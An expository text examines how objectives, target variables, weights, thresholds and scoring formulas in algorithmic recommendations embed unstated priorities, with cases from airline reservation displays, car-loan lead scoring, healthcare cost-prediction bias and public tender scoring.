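# Hidden value judgements in AI recommendations: how objectives, weights and thresholds set an organisation's priorities

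## What does it mean for a recommendation to contain a value judgement?

An AI recommendation is a ranked list, a single proposed option or a flag that software computes from data so that someone can act on it. Companies and public bodies use these recommendations to pick suppliers, decide which customers to call first and choose transactions to review. Each recommendation depends partly on predictions and measurements and partly on priorities, such as how much cost matters relative to speed. A value judgement here is a decision about what is worth having and how much of something else to give up for it.

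Suppose a manufacturer needs a machine part (the figures are invented). Firm A asks €100,000 and will probably deliver in 13 weeks, firm B asks €106,000 and needs 10 weeks, and firm C asks €115,000 and needs 7. The purchasing software lists B first and labels it "best". B comes first only if saving a week is worth between €2,000 and €3,000. At a lower value A would come first, and at a higher value C would. The software therefore works as if a week had a price in that range, even if nobody at the manufacturer has ever discussed what a week is worth.

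### The forecast and the valuation

The claim that firm A will probably deliver in 13 weeks is factual. The buyer can check it when the part arrives, and can count how often such forecasts came true over a few hundred orders. The claim that a week saved is worth €2,500 is evaluative, and the buyer can't refute it with delivery records. Two manufacturers could accept the same forecasts and rank the three firms differently without either being wrong, because one has a full warehouse and the other has a stopped production line.

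The second manufacturer would be partly right to say that its figure is plain accounting, since an idle line costs a certain amount each week. That is a good reason to do the calculation, but somebody must first decide which losses to count. The calculation usually includes lost revenue, but it may or may not include staff overtime or working conditions at the supplier's plant.

The forecast also reflects some priorities. Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023), in *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments*, point out that training a predictive model means choosing a measure of error to minimise, and that developers sometimes choose one because it is easy to compute. A common choice is the sum of squared errors, which counts one forecast that is ten weeks out as much as a hundred forecasts that are one week out. It also treats a part that comes a week early as no better than one that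 comes a week late. A buyer might well disagree with both weightings.

### Where priorities enter

A priority can enter at several points between the raw data and the list on the buyer's screen. The table shows these points in roughly the order the data reach them.

| Term | Meaning | In the buyer's software |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy | Something measurable that stands in for what the organisation cares about | Late deliveries on record, standing in for reliability |
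| Target variable | The outcome that developers train a predictive model to predict | Weeks from order to delivery |
| Criterion | One of the features on which the system compares options | Price, delivery time |
| Constraint | A condition that an option must meet to stay in the comparison | A valid safety certificate |
| Weight | The number by which the system multiplies a criterion's score before adding up the scores | The points for each week saved |
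| Objective function | The quantity that the builders set the system to make as large or as small as possible | The total score |
| Threshold | The score above which the system flags, accepts or passes on a case | The score at which an order needs no manager's signature |
| Default | The setting or preference that applies when nobody has chosen one | The weights that came with the software |

Mathematically, solving an optimisation problem means finding the decision x that maximises the objective function f(x), subject to constraints of the form g(x) ≤ 0 or h(x) = 0. For the buyer, x is the choice among three firms. Laufer and colleagues observe that even x involves an assumption, because the method compares only the options that somebody has listed. If nobody entered "repair the old part", repairing it never gets a score. They hold that writing down an objective "immediately invokes values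 judgements", since the modeller has to decide which goals to include and how much each one counts.

Proxies are hard to avoid, because a computer can only work on what somebody has measured. *Culture in the Code* (2026) states that AI systems optimise objectives that people construct as proxies for goals, and that those goals are themselves imperfect expressions of values.

 

A lecture in Stanford's *Algorithms in the World* series describes how Bogotá's transport authority measured average speeds on a road with two Bluetooth sensors that timed passing phones. The sensors missed every vehicle without a Bluetooth device and usually could not tell a car from a bus or a bicycle. A congestion policy based on those readings would give most weight to the travellers the sensors happened to detect.

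Whether a goal becomes a constraint or a weight also matters. *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs* (2026) describes hard constraints as setting the limits within which a system pursues its objectives, while weights let it trade several values against each other. If a safety certificate is a constraint, no discount can make up for a missing one. But a constraint also provides no incentive to exceed the minimum. Laufer and colleagues give the example of a housing developer who must include a certain number of rent-stabilised flats, where the most profitable plan will tend to include exactly that number. They also compare two ways of running city transport. A private operator can maximise profit subject to a required level of access for poorer districts, or a public agency can maximise access subject to a budget. Both approaches take account of access and money, but they can leave those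 districts with very different services.

### The exchange rate inside a weighted score

The simplest scoring system adds up two criteria:

S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Let x₁ be the euros saved and x₂ the weeks saved, each against some reference offer. The score stays the same when w₁Δx₁ + w₂Δx₂ = 0, which gives Δx₁ = −(w₂/w₁)Δx₂. If x₂ rises by one week, x₁ can therefore fall by w₂/w₁ euros without lowering the score. With w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 2,500, the system gives up €2,500 in savings for one week. The ratio w₂/w₁ is the exchange rate, which is how much of one criterion a system gives up for one unit of another.

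The ratio exists whenever w₁ is not zero, whether a committee argued over the weights, a vendor supplied them, or a training procedure fitted them to past purchases. Equal weights set the rate at one unit for one unit, so the rate depends on the units somebody chose. Leaving out delivery time sets its value at zero. With a more complicated formula the rate can change from case to case, but at any point it is still the ratio of the two marginal weights, meaning the effect on the score of a small change in each criterion. A rule that compares prices first and uses delivery time only to break ties has no finite exchange rate, but it still puts price ahead of delivery time.

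*Ratings and rankings* (2011) warns against reading a criterion's nominal weight as a measure of its importance. If three suppliers quote almost the same price, even a large weight on price will hardly affect their ranking.

Even a prominent formula can set an exchange rate between goals without any explicit discussion of it. The United Nations Development Programme's Human Development Index ranks countries by combining life expectancy, education and income. In 2010 the UNDP replaced the arithmetic mean of the three components with the geometric mean, so that a strong result on one would no longer fully offset a weak result on another. In *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, Ravallion (2011) calculated that the new formula valued an extra year of life expectancy at $0.51 of annual income per person in Zimbabwe and about $9,000 in the richest countries. A policy that raised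 Zimbabwean incomes by 52 cents and cut life expectancy by a year would therefore have improved the country's score. Zimbabwe's figure was so low because the geometric mean responds to proportional changes, and the country's income was so near the bottom of the index's scale that half a dollar was a large proportional gain on that scale. Ravallion noted that the annual reports had never explicitly discussed these rates.

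Francisco Rodriguez, who defended the index, objected that it was "incorrect" to calculate such valuations at all. Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, replied that Rodriguez himself had criticised the old index for assuming constant trade-offs, which is a complaint about the rate at which the index exchanges one component for another. Ravallion is clearly right about the arithmetic. Rodriguez's objection is stronger when applied to how the index is used, because a country index is not itself a choice between incomes and lives. That defence is weaker for a purchasing system, because its list leads to an order.

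A deeper objection is that some goods have no common measure, so no number of euros is the right price for a safer workplace, for example. Stanford's lecture calls this incommensurability and notes that converting everything into money involves abstraction and idealisation. If the objection holds, it is a reason not to use a weighted score for those goods, but a score already in use still sets an exchange rate between them.

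### Chosen, concealed or never considered

A priority can get into a formula in three ways. Somebody may have chosen it and said so, as when a buyer tells bidders in advance what a week is worth. Somebody may have chosen it and kept it quiet. Or it may have come in with a default, a convenient dataset or a programmer's guess, without anyone consciously choosing it. The third way causes most of the difficulties in the chapters that follow. The result is an unstated priority, a ranking of goals that a system applies but its organisation has never put into words.

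Airline reservation screens are the classic case of a hidden value judgement. In the 1970s and 1980s, American airlines built computer systems that travel agents used to look up and book flights, including competitors' flights. Each screen showed about seven lines, and agents were most likely to book the first flight listed. According to the Department of Transportation's *Fair Displays of Airline Services in Computer Reservations Systems (CRSs)* (1997), every airline-owned system favoured its owner's flights before regulation. A federal rule banned the use of an airline's identity to rank flights from November 1984.

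It is harder to establish how much the favouritism earned. Rezendes (1988), in *Competition in the Airline Computerized Reservation System Industry*, told Congress that the owners' analyses estimated the gain from owning a system at 9 to 24 per cent of airline revenue before the rule and 9 to 15 per cent after it. The ranges overlap, and the government attributed the remaining gains to good business relations between owners and agents. The figures show that owning a system increased revenue, but they do not isolate the effect of the order in which flights appeared on the screen.

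Owners could also keep some of the advantage by using criteria that looked neutral. United Airlines was a principal owner of the Apollo system, which gave heavy weight to how close a flight's departure was to the time the traveller had asked for. This pushed connecting flights, which suited United's network, above one-stop flights on a single plane that often got passengers there sooner. Alaska Airlines, which flew many of those one-stop flights, estimated that it could lose $15 million a year. The dispute was over how much weight to give a convenient departure relative to a short journey. The Department of Transportation banned displays like Apollo's in 1997, but it had earlier declined to prescribe a full set of ranking criteria, partly because it doubted that there was a single best way to display flights.

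Regulators later moved from banning display bias towards requiring its disclosure. Most of the rules lapsed in January 2004, but the Federal Register (2004) records that the ban continued for a six-month transition. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Electronic Airline Information Systems* (2016), a system may now favour particular airlines if it discloses this in a notice at the top of each results page. The notice reveals the priority without changing the ranking.

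In *What Is Computer Ethics?* (1985), the philosopher James Moor discussed American Airlines' reservation system, SABRE, and imagined a programmer trying to write a completely unbiased one. The programmer would still have to decide whether to list airlines alphabetically, how many flights to show at once, and whether to include those that leave just before the requested time. Each decision favours somebody. Moor compared the programmer to a builder, who must settle many details that the specifications leave open, and called the results "invisible programming values". He distinguished them from deliberate abuse, such as that of a programmer who diverted fractions of a cent from bank customers' interest into his own account.

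Moor added that even the programmers are unaware of some of these values. Operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant had trained on a simulator that could produce one malfunction leading to another, but not several independent malfunctions at once, which is what they faced in the accident. Leaving such combinations out of the program implied that they were not worth practising, though quite possibly nobody had thought of it that way.

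Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum also discussed the airline displays in *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996). They called a system biased when it systematically and unfairly discriminates against some people or groups in favour of others. They traced bias to attitudes and institutions that existed before the system, to technical limits and design decisions, and to changes in the setting where people use it, and they stressed that it can enter unconsciously and despite good intentions. The idea of a value judgement is broader than their definition of bias, because a value judgement need not be unfair. A firm may want to know that its software prices a week at €2,500 even if that price is unfair to no one.

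Nissenbaum returned to the question of intention with Laufer and Gilbert in 2023. They imagine a shirt company whose software minimises the cost of textiles and recommends a new factory, where conditions turn out to be dangerous. They call the omission of working conditions from the formula careless if the designer did not know about the danger, and deliberate if the designer did. The formula is the same in both cases, so an investigator has to look for evidence outside it. Such evidence turned up in the airline disputes. American had asked regulators to reduce the use of total travel time as a ranking factor in rival systems, and its internal documents showed that this factor tended to push American's own flights down the screen.

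## How does the choice of what to predict decide who is the best customer?

A predictive model can only learn to predict the kind of thing a company records, such as orders, payments, complaints or cancelled contracts. Companies don't record who their "best customer" is, so somebody has to choose a target variable before training the model. Customers who score high on it go to the top of the list, and the sales staff call them first. The finished system rarely shows why its builders chose that variable, so the most detailed account of such a choice comes from a researcher who worked alongside them.

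### How "quality" became a credit score above 500

In *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, Passi and Barocas (2019) draw on fieldwork in the data science team of a large American e-commerce and media company. One of them worked there as a data scientist from June to November 2017, conducted more than 50 interviews and wrote over 400 pages of notes. A subsidiary, CarCorp (all company and staff names are pseudonyms), collected the details of people who wanted a car loan but had bad credit or a short credit history. It sold these details, known as leads, to car dealers.

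CarCorp's project manager, Brian, wanted to improve the quality of the leads so that dealers would keep buying them. His colleagues disagreed about how to judge quality, with some looking at a person's salary and others at whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They agreed that a good lead brought the dealer business. According to Ron, a business analyst, they narrowed this down to how likely the person was to buy a car, or to get a loan for one, at that dealer. Quality now meant financeability, and because dealers approved loans by different rules, the task became matching each person with the dealer most likely to approve a loan.

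That required records of dealers' past decisions, and CarCorp had few. It processed nearly two million leads in 2017, but few dealers reported which applicants they had approved, because they had little to gain from it. The data scientists said matching was impossible without this information and told the business team to start collecting it. In the meantime, both teams looked for a substitute in the data they already had.

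They settled on credit scores, which strongly influence dealers' decisions. CarCorp had scores for only about a tenth of its leads, so they planned to predict the rest. The scores it had were ranges from affiliates and other outside firms, and these overlapped. One firm might use 476 to 525 and another 451 to 500. CarCorp couldn't get exact scores from credit bureaus because American law required each person's consent, and people had no reason to give it to a firm that didn't lend money.

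Alex, a data scientist, was trying to reconcile the ranges when the business analysts found a shortcut. Market research, and to some extent word of mouth, suggested that a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chance of approval. Alex could then split everyone into two groups at 500, and a good lead became anyone above it.

Even this didn't work, because too many people fell in the range from 476 to 525, which includes scores on both sides of the line. Alex's best models did slightly better than a coin toss. Marcus, who managed data science projects, found some free tax statistics by postal area, but they didn't help. The credit bureau Experian sold better data, but the team wouldn't buy it without knowing whether it would help, which Alex couldn't tell until they had it. Two months later the company halted the project. Alex blamed the data. Ron thought the business side had expected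 "magic", and pointed out that nearly everyone in the database had credit problems, for thousands of different reasons that no dataset recorded. By then, as Passi and Barocas observe, Ron was explaining why the team couldn't sort people around a score of 500, although the original question was what makes a lead good.

Matching would have given almost everyone some chance of reaching a dealer, but it would also have reproduced any prejudices in the dealers' past decisions. Under the 500 rule, people with lower scores might never have reached any dealer, even one who had financed such people before, but the rule might also have brought dealers some customers they would previously have ignored. Passi and Barocas don't think either version is obviously better, and they report that the staff never explicitly debated the ethics of the choice. A person with a score of 490 would have lost out because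 of missing records, a consent rule and a convenient round number, although nobody at CarCorp had decided that such people should get fewer offers.

From the start, every definition of quality was based on what suited the dealer, not on whether the loan was good for the borrower. That is understandable, since dealers paid CarCorp and borrowers did not, but it still put dealers' interests ahead of borrowers'.

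CarCorp's project is a single case, and it never went live, so nobody could measure its effect on applicants. *Measurement as Bricolage* (Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence that the process is common. It reports interviews with fifteen data scientists in education and healthcare, who typically built their targets from whatever data they had. One of them first measured the complications of diabetes by heart disease, found heart disease hard to predict, and switched to kidney function. Several had fixed cut-offs for predictive performance but were flexible about whether the target captured the right thing. The researchers suggest this is because performance comes as a single number, while judging a target takes several kinds of evidence.

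Another participant wanted to predict the "academic work ethic" of new university students and defined it as the gap between their school grades and the grades expected from their test scores. Of two students with the same grades, the one with the higher test scores therefore counts as less hard-working. The participant saw some support for the measure in later drop-out rates, but this view of effort is debatable. Participants didn't always settle for what was convenient, however. A third had a model that predicted coeliac disease test results quite well, but abandoned it on realising that doctors had only tested patients who already looked ill.

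### One scholarship or four

The target at CarCorp changed gradually, but an organisation can also choose one deliberately. Passi and Barocas give the example of American universities that use "financial-aid leveraging", and quote a calculation by the journalist Matthew Quirk. A $20,000 scholarship would cover a needy student's full tuition at some universities. The university can instead split it among four wealthier applicants who would probably go elsewhere without a discount. Each gets $5,000 and pays the remaining $15,000, which brings in $60,000 a year, or $240,000 over four years.

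The target here is how strongly each applicant responds to price. A model that predicts this accurately will direct money towards people who can afford most of the fee. Passi and Barocas write that the practice has increased support for wealthier applicants at the expense of equally qualified poorer ones. The same applicant records could serve another purpose. Passi and Barocas cite Jack Cook, who suggested looking for the most diverse group of students that would reach a given graduation rate.

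Cook blamed the question the university asked. Peter Danielson put more of the blame on data mining, which makes such questions easy to ask. Passi and Barocas find both accounts incomplete because neither covers the stage at which staff decide what student quality means and how to balance it against cost and diversity. The CarCorp project supports their view, since most of the important decisions there came after Brian had stated the goal.

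Quirk's calculation also holds only if the four students would otherwise have gone elsewhere. If they would have come anyway, the university has given away $20,000 for nothing. It therefore needs to predict how much the discount raises each applicant's chance of enrolling, which is different from how likely they are to enrol. The same distinction matters when companies decide which customers to contact.

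### Three customers and three winners

Suppose a shop can afford to contact only one of three customers. The figures are invented. The margin is what the shop earns on a sale after paying for the goods.

| | Customer A | Customer B | Customer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of buying if not contacted | 90% | 30% | 10% |
| Chance of buying if contacted | 91% | 50% | 14% |
| Margin on a purchase | €100 | €60 | €500 |
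| Extra purchases per 100 contacts | 1 | 20 | 4 |
| Extra margin per contact | €1 | €12 | €20 |

The same forecasts can put a different customer first depending on the target. Suppose p₀ is the chance of a purchase without contact, p₁ is the chance with it, and m is the margin. A model that predicts purchases ranks customers by p₀ or p₁, and A ranks first on both. A model of extra purchases ranks them by p₁ − p₀, which puts B first. A model of extra margin ranks them by m(p₁ − p₀), which puts C first with €500 × 0.04 = €20.

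Ranking by chance of purchase picks out the shop's loyal customers. It also makes the sales team look good, because 91 of every 100 calls to customers like A end in a sale, though 90 of those sales would have happened without the call. Multiplying the chance of purchase by the margin still puts A first, because the expected margin after a call is €91 for A, €30 for B and €70 for C.

Ranking by extra purchases counts every extra sale equally, whatever it earns. That may suit a firm that wants as many new users as possible. Ranking by extra margin counts one more sale to C as much as about eight to B, and it leaves out whether customers benefit from what they buy. Of every hundred customers like C who get a call, 86 don't buy, and this ranking gives no weight to their irritation. If a call costs €15, only C is worth contacting.

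A firm can learn the chance of purchase from ordinary sales records. Nobody can observe p₁ − p₀ for a single customer, who either gets a call or doesn't. To estimate this difference, the firm has to contact some customers at random, leave similar ones alone and compare the two groups. This takes time and loses some sales, so the available data push firms towards A, much as they pushed CarCorp towards credit scores.

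Experiments suggest that the choice of what to predict also matters in practice. *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (2023) describes a trial with over 53,000 American college students that aimed to get them to renew their financial aid by an early deadline. In one year, reminding everybody raised early filing by 6.4 percentage points from a base of 37 per cent. The researchers found that targeting the students least likely to renew was detrimental, and that targeting those with a middling chance worked best. They estimated that reminding half of the students, chosen by their preferred rule, would achieve about 75 per cent of the benefit of reminding everybody.

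A company's experiment in *Guardrailed Uplift Targeting* (2025) gave a similar result. The company had sent retention messages to every customer whose retention score fell below 0.391. A policy based on the messages' effect selected only 6.47 per cent of customers and still improved retention, partly because customers with very low scores had reacted badly to being contacted. The marketing scholar Eva Ascarza had already warned in a 2018 article that targeting high-risk customers might be ineffective. The article won a prize for its long-term influence, according to the American Marketing Association's *Eva Ascarza Receives 2023 Weitz-Winer-O'Dell Award for "Retention Futility"* (2023). The customers most at risk may still be the right ones to contact, but a firm can't tell from the risk alone.

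### Medical cost as a stand-in for illness

The best-measured case of a badly chosen target comes from American healthcare. Health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to help choose patients. By industry estimates, such tools score roughly 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used one. It predicted a patient's total medical costs for the next year from one year of insurance claims, without using race. Hospitals treated the prediction as a measure of how much care the patient needed.

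Outside researchers rarely see a commercial system's target, but this team had the system's inputs and scores, as well as the patients' later medical records. The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. At the 97th percentile of scores, above which the hospital automatically identified patients for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

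The software's cost forecasts, though, showed little racial bias. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. But the hospital and other providers spent $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so an accurate forecast of cost gave a sicker Black patient the same score as a healthier White one. All of the patients had insurance, so the researchers pointed to other barriers to care, such as transport, childcare, distrust of the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients.

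To estimate how many places this affected, the team ran a simulation. They replaced the healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those automatically identified for extra help rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The higher figure, the study's best known, describes an ideal allocation based on illnesses the patients turned out to have, and no model the team trained came close to it.

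The team trained three new models that differed only in their target. "Avoidable costs" means the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays. For each target, the table shows what share of all costs and of all active chronic conditions the top 3 per cent of patients accounted for, and how many of those patients were Black.

| Target variable | Share of all costs | Share of all chronic conditions | Black patients in the top group |
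|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

When the target changed from total costs to chronic conditions, the selected patients accounted for 4.4 percentage points less of the costs and 4.3 points more of the illness, and the share of Black patients among them nearly doubled. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that a reasonable person could have defended any of the three targets. The programme was partly meant to save money, and cost was the usual target across the industry.

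How strongly one condemns the original software depends on its purpose. *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms* (2024) reanalyses the case with a statistical test of whether another algorithm could reduce the racial gap without losing accuracy. The test found that one could when accuracy was measured on health, but did not support that conclusion when accuracy was measured on cost. The cost result is only a limited defence of the software, because the replacement algorithm was still trained to predict health and was therefore at a disadvantage on cost. Even so, a hospital that openly ran the programme to save money would have had a better case for predicting cost than one that said it was looking for the sickest patients.

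The software referred everyone above the 55th percentile to a doctor, who considered whether to enrol them. Doctors could therefore have corrected the list, but they corrected very little of it. Of the patients who joined, 19.2 per cent were Black. That share would have been 18.3 per cent if the hospital had chosen at random among people with the same scores, and 29.2 per cent if it had chosen by predicted chronic conditions.

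Even a perfect forecast of illness wouldn't necessarily identify the patients who would benefit most from the programme. Obermeyer and colleagues note that hospitals want to find these patients and assume they are the ones with the greatest needs. This is like ranking the three customers by p₀ and assuming that p₁ − p₀ follows the same order. The assumption may be better for nursing care than for sales calls, but the study didn't test it.

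### The repair and what followed

The researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients across the country. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. The excess fell to 7,758 conditions, a reduction of 84 per cent. (Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* gives 86 per cent, but the paper's counts give 84.) This was a trial on the manufacturer's data, and the paper describes releasing the new model to hospitals only as a goal.

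Within days, New York's financial services and health departments told UnitedHealth Group to show that its program Impact Pro was not racially discriminatory or to stop using it, according to Fox 5 New York's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*. UnitedHealth defended the product, the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019) reported.

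More than four years later, Obermeyer (2024) told the US Senate Finance Committee in *AI will transform medicine and the health care system* that many of the biased algorithms were still in use, and that many developers still described predictions of cost as predictions of "health risks" or "health needs". Obermeyer gave no count, so it is hard to know how many hospitals this affects. Obermeyer also urged public health programmes to make developers state exactly what their software predicts before paying for it, something a buyer can ask for without seeing any code.

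### Why accuracy tests miss the problem

This large error survived years of professional use partly because of how the algorithms were tested. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten of the most widely used algorithms of this kind, including the one in the study, it scored them on how well they predicted cost, so an algorithm that wrongly used cost as a measure of need could score very well.

Let Y be what the organisation cares about, such as illness, and Y′ the proxy in its records, such as cost. The model f turns a patient's data X into a prediction. The usual test averages ℓ(Y′, f(X)) over patients left out of training, where ℓ measures the size of the error. Y doesn't appear in this formula, so the result is the same however far illness and cost diverge. Testing on separate patients shows whether the model has merely memorised its training examples, but not whether cost was the right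 thing to predict, because both groups' records use cost as the proxy. Passi and Barocas conclude that when training and test data carry the same labelling errors, there is no way to know when the model is wrong.

In an invented example, two patients are equally ill, but one costs €9,000 a year and the other costs €6,000 because the clinic is hard for them to reach. A model that predicts these costs exactly has no error and ranks the first patient higher. A model that predicts €7,500 for both ranks them equally, as their illness warrants, but is scored as less accurate.

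The same thing can happen when a developer adds more data, which most people expect to do no harm. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, describe two people with identical arrest records, one of whom lives in a heavily policed area. The model's builders want to predict crime but only have data on arrests. Adding the neighbourhood improves the forecast of arrests, because the person in the heavily policed area is more likely to be arrested again. But that person probably committed fewer offences for the same number of arrests, so if the neighbourhood has little effect on crime itself, the forecast of crime gets worse. They prove that, for models of a common form, leaving out a feature improves predictions of the true outcome (here, crime) if, given the other features, that feature is correlated with the proxy (arrests) in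 one direction and with the true outcome in the other. If the proxy differs from the true outcome only by random noise, more data help as usual.

They also tried this on the data that Obermeyer and colleagues released, which is synthetic to protect patients' privacy. One model predicted cost from 150 features, and another from 128, which excluded past spending and demographic details. At every programme size, the smaller model found more patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, and it enrolled more Black patients. But a buyer who compared models by how accurately they predicted cost would generally prefer the larger one.

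Software that flags exceptions can have the same weakness. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) describes how Britain's Department for Work and Pensions wanted to find fraudulent benefit claims but used any inaccuracy in a claim, including honest mistakes, as its proxy for fraud. A model that mainly picked out confused claimants could look like a good fraud detector when tested on past inaccuracies.

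Coston proposes an additional test. The evaluator names an outcome that the model should not be predicting, such as race, and checks whether the model's average error is larger on that outcome than on every acceptable proxy. In an admissions example, a model passed this test for gender but not for race. A sound model can fail the test, so a failure is inconclusive. A pass is also limited evidence, because the test covers only the outcomes the evaluator named and the acceptable proxies may all share the same flaw.

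A more direct check is to obtain the true outcome, or something much closer to it, for at least a small group. Obermeyer's team found the gap because they had diagnoses and laboratory results as well as bills. A data scientist interviewed by Guerdan and colleagues wanted to know how well children could read but had proper test scores from only a few schools. The solution was to predict reading ability from the children's first lessons in the software and check the predictions against those scores. CarCorp could have done something similar by paying a few dealers to report which applicants they approved. That would have tested whether a score of 500 was a good guide to dealers' decisions, but not whether those decisions were the right thing to predict.

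## How do weights and scoring formulas decide which supplier is best?

Choosing a target variable settles what a system predicts, but a buyer comparing suppliers usually cares about several outcomes. Even with perfect forecasts of price, delivery time and quality, the software has to combine them into one ranking, usually with the weighted-sum method. Most of the evidence about this method comes from public tenders, because public buyers publish their criteria and keep records of losing bids. Any software that adds up weighted scores does the same arithmetic.

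The weighted score in the first chapter used euros and weeks directly. In a tender, a scoring formula first turns each raw fact, such as a price in euros, into points. For two criteria, the total score of supplier i is then

Sᵢ = w₁s₁(pᵢ) + w₂s₂(qᵢ)

where pᵢ is the price, qᵢ the delivery time, w₁ and w₂ the weights, and s₁ and s₂ the scoring formulas. The supplier with the highest total wins. Many buyers build the weight into the formula, so that a criterion weighted at 40 per cent earns up to 40 points.

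Stilger, Siderius and Van Raaij (2017) write in *A Comparative Study of Formulas for Choosing the Economically Most Advantageous Tender* that buyers and bidders often debate the criteria, sometimes even in court, but that buyers often choose a scoring formula without carefully analysing its properties. This is an industry insider's judgement, as Siderius ran a company that handles electronic tenders.

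### Three bids and four formulas

Telgen and Schotanus (2010), in *Supplier selection requires full transparency*, work through a tender with three bids. The buyer has published the weights, 40 per cent for price and 60 per cent for delivery, but not the scoring formulas. Delivery earns 60 − q points, where q is the delivery time in weeks. For price, they try four formulas, in which p is the supplier's price and m is the lowest price bid. The table gives the price points and, after the arrow, the total.

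| | Supplier 1 | Supplier 2 | Supplier 3 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | €4,200 | €4,500 | €4,750 | |
| Delivery time | 18 weeks | 15 weeks | 13 weeks | |
| Delivery points | 42 | 45 | 47 | |
| Absolute linear: 40 − 0.002p | 31.6 → 73.6 | 31.0 → 76.0 | 30.5 → 77.5 | Supplier 3 |
| Absolute curved: 40√((5,000 − p)/5,000) | 16.0 → 58.0 | 12.6 → 57.6 | 8.9 → 55.9 | Supplier 1 |
| Relative linear: 75 − 35p/m | 40.0 → 82.0 | 37.5 → 82.5 | 35.4 → 82.4 | Supplier 2 |
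| Relative curved: 40m/p | 40.0 → 82.0 | 37.3 → 82.3 | 35.4 → 82.4 | Supplier 3 |

An absolute formula scores each bid by itself, while a relative formula also uses the other bids, in this case the lowest price. All four formulas look like reasonable ways to award up to 40 points for a low price, yet they produce three different winners from the same bids and published weights.

Converting the points back into euros shows why. Supplier 2 charges €300 more than supplier 1 and delivers three weeks sooner, which comes to €100 for each week saved. Supplier 3 charges €250 more than supplier 2 and delivers two weeks sooner, which comes to €125 a week. Supplier 1 has the best bid if a week saved is worth less than €100 to the buyer, supplier 2 if it is worth between €100 and €125, and supplier 3 if it is worth more than €125.

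Under the absolute linear formula, a week is worth one point and a euro 0.002 points. This makes a week worth €500, and supplier 3 wins easily. Under the relative linear formula, a euro is worth 35/4,200 points, so a week is worth €120 and supplier 2 wins. Under the curved formulas, the value of a week depends on the price. With the absolute curved formula, it falls from €100 at supplier 1's price to €56 at supplier 3's. With the relative one, it rises from €105 to €134, which lets supplier 3 win by less than 0.04 points.

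So the same 60 per cent weight on delivery can make a week worth €56 or €500. Someone who sets price to 40 and delivery to 60 on a program's settings screen has not yet decided what a week is worth.

### Making any supplier win

Telgen and Schotanus turn the example into three theorems. Suppose both formulas are linear, with g₁ points lost for each extra euro and g₂ points lost for each extra week. Supplier 1 then beats supplier 2 when

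w₁g₁(p₂ − p₁) > w₂g₂(q₁ − q₂)

Each weight is always multiplied by its gradient, the number of points per euro or per week, so doubling a weight and halving its gradient changes no comparison. Once the gradients are fixed, though, changing the weights changes the exchange rate, which is w₂g₂/(w₁g₁) euros a week. Their first theorem, that weights "do not play a role in the comparison of total scores", is therefore too strong if taken literally. It holds for a buyer who publishes the weights and keeps the gradients open, since that buyer can later offset any weight by changing its gradient.

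According to the second theorem, such a buyer can make any supplier win by choosing the gradient of an absolute formula after opening the bids. In the example, each week of delivery time counts for one point. Supplier 3 then wins if each euro counts for less than 0.008 points, supplier 2 wins between 0.008 and 0.01, and supplier 1 wins above 0.01. If a steeper formula gives negative scores, the buyer can add 100 points to every total without changing the ranking. The third theorem extends this result to relative formulas. For example, raising the 35 in 75 − 35p/m to anything above 42 puts supplier 1 ahead of supplier 2.

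The theorems assume that no weighted average of the other bids beats a supplier's bid on every criterion. For example, combining 40 per cent of supplier 1's bid with 60 per cent of supplier 3's gives an imaginary bid of €4,530 and 15 weeks. Supplier 2 meets the condition because it offers 15 weeks for €4,500. A supplier that was both the most expensive and the slowest would not meet it, and no sensible gradient could make that supplier win. "Any supplier" in the theorems therefore means any supplier that meets this condition.

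Telgen and Schotanus recommend publishing the whole formula in advance (a later chapter covers what the law requires). This stops the buyer from adjusting the formula after seeing the bids to pick a winner, and they argue that it also improves the bids. A supplier often has to decide whether to put staff on overtime and deliver sooner at a higher price. If it knows that the buyer values each week saved at €120, and it can save a week for €80, it has a reason to offer faster delivery. If it knows only that delivery counts for 60 per cent, it has to guess whether delivering sooner would make up for the higher price.

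### When a losing bid changes the winner

Publishing a relative formula doesn't give suppliers this information, because the points depend on bids that nobody has seen yet. A relative formula also allows a bid with no chance of winning to change which supplier wins. Suppose a fourth supplier joins the example with a price of €3,400 and a delivery time of 30 weeks. Under the relative linear formula it gets 40 points for price and 30 for delivery, and its total of 70 puts it last. But its bid lowers m, the lowest price, from €4,200 to €3,400, so each extra euro loses a supplier more points and the value of a week drops from €120 to €97. Supplier 1 now has 73.8 points, supplier 2 has 73.7 and supplier 3 has 73.1. Supplier 1 therefore wins instead of supplier 2, although neither changed its bid.

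This is a rank reversal, a change of winner caused by adding or removing an option that does not win. Telgen and Schotanus calculate that a fourth bid at any price below €3,500 would have put supplier 1 ahead of supplier 2. They point out that supplier 1 could arrange this by asking a friendly firm to submit a bid that is low in price but otherwise uncompetitive.

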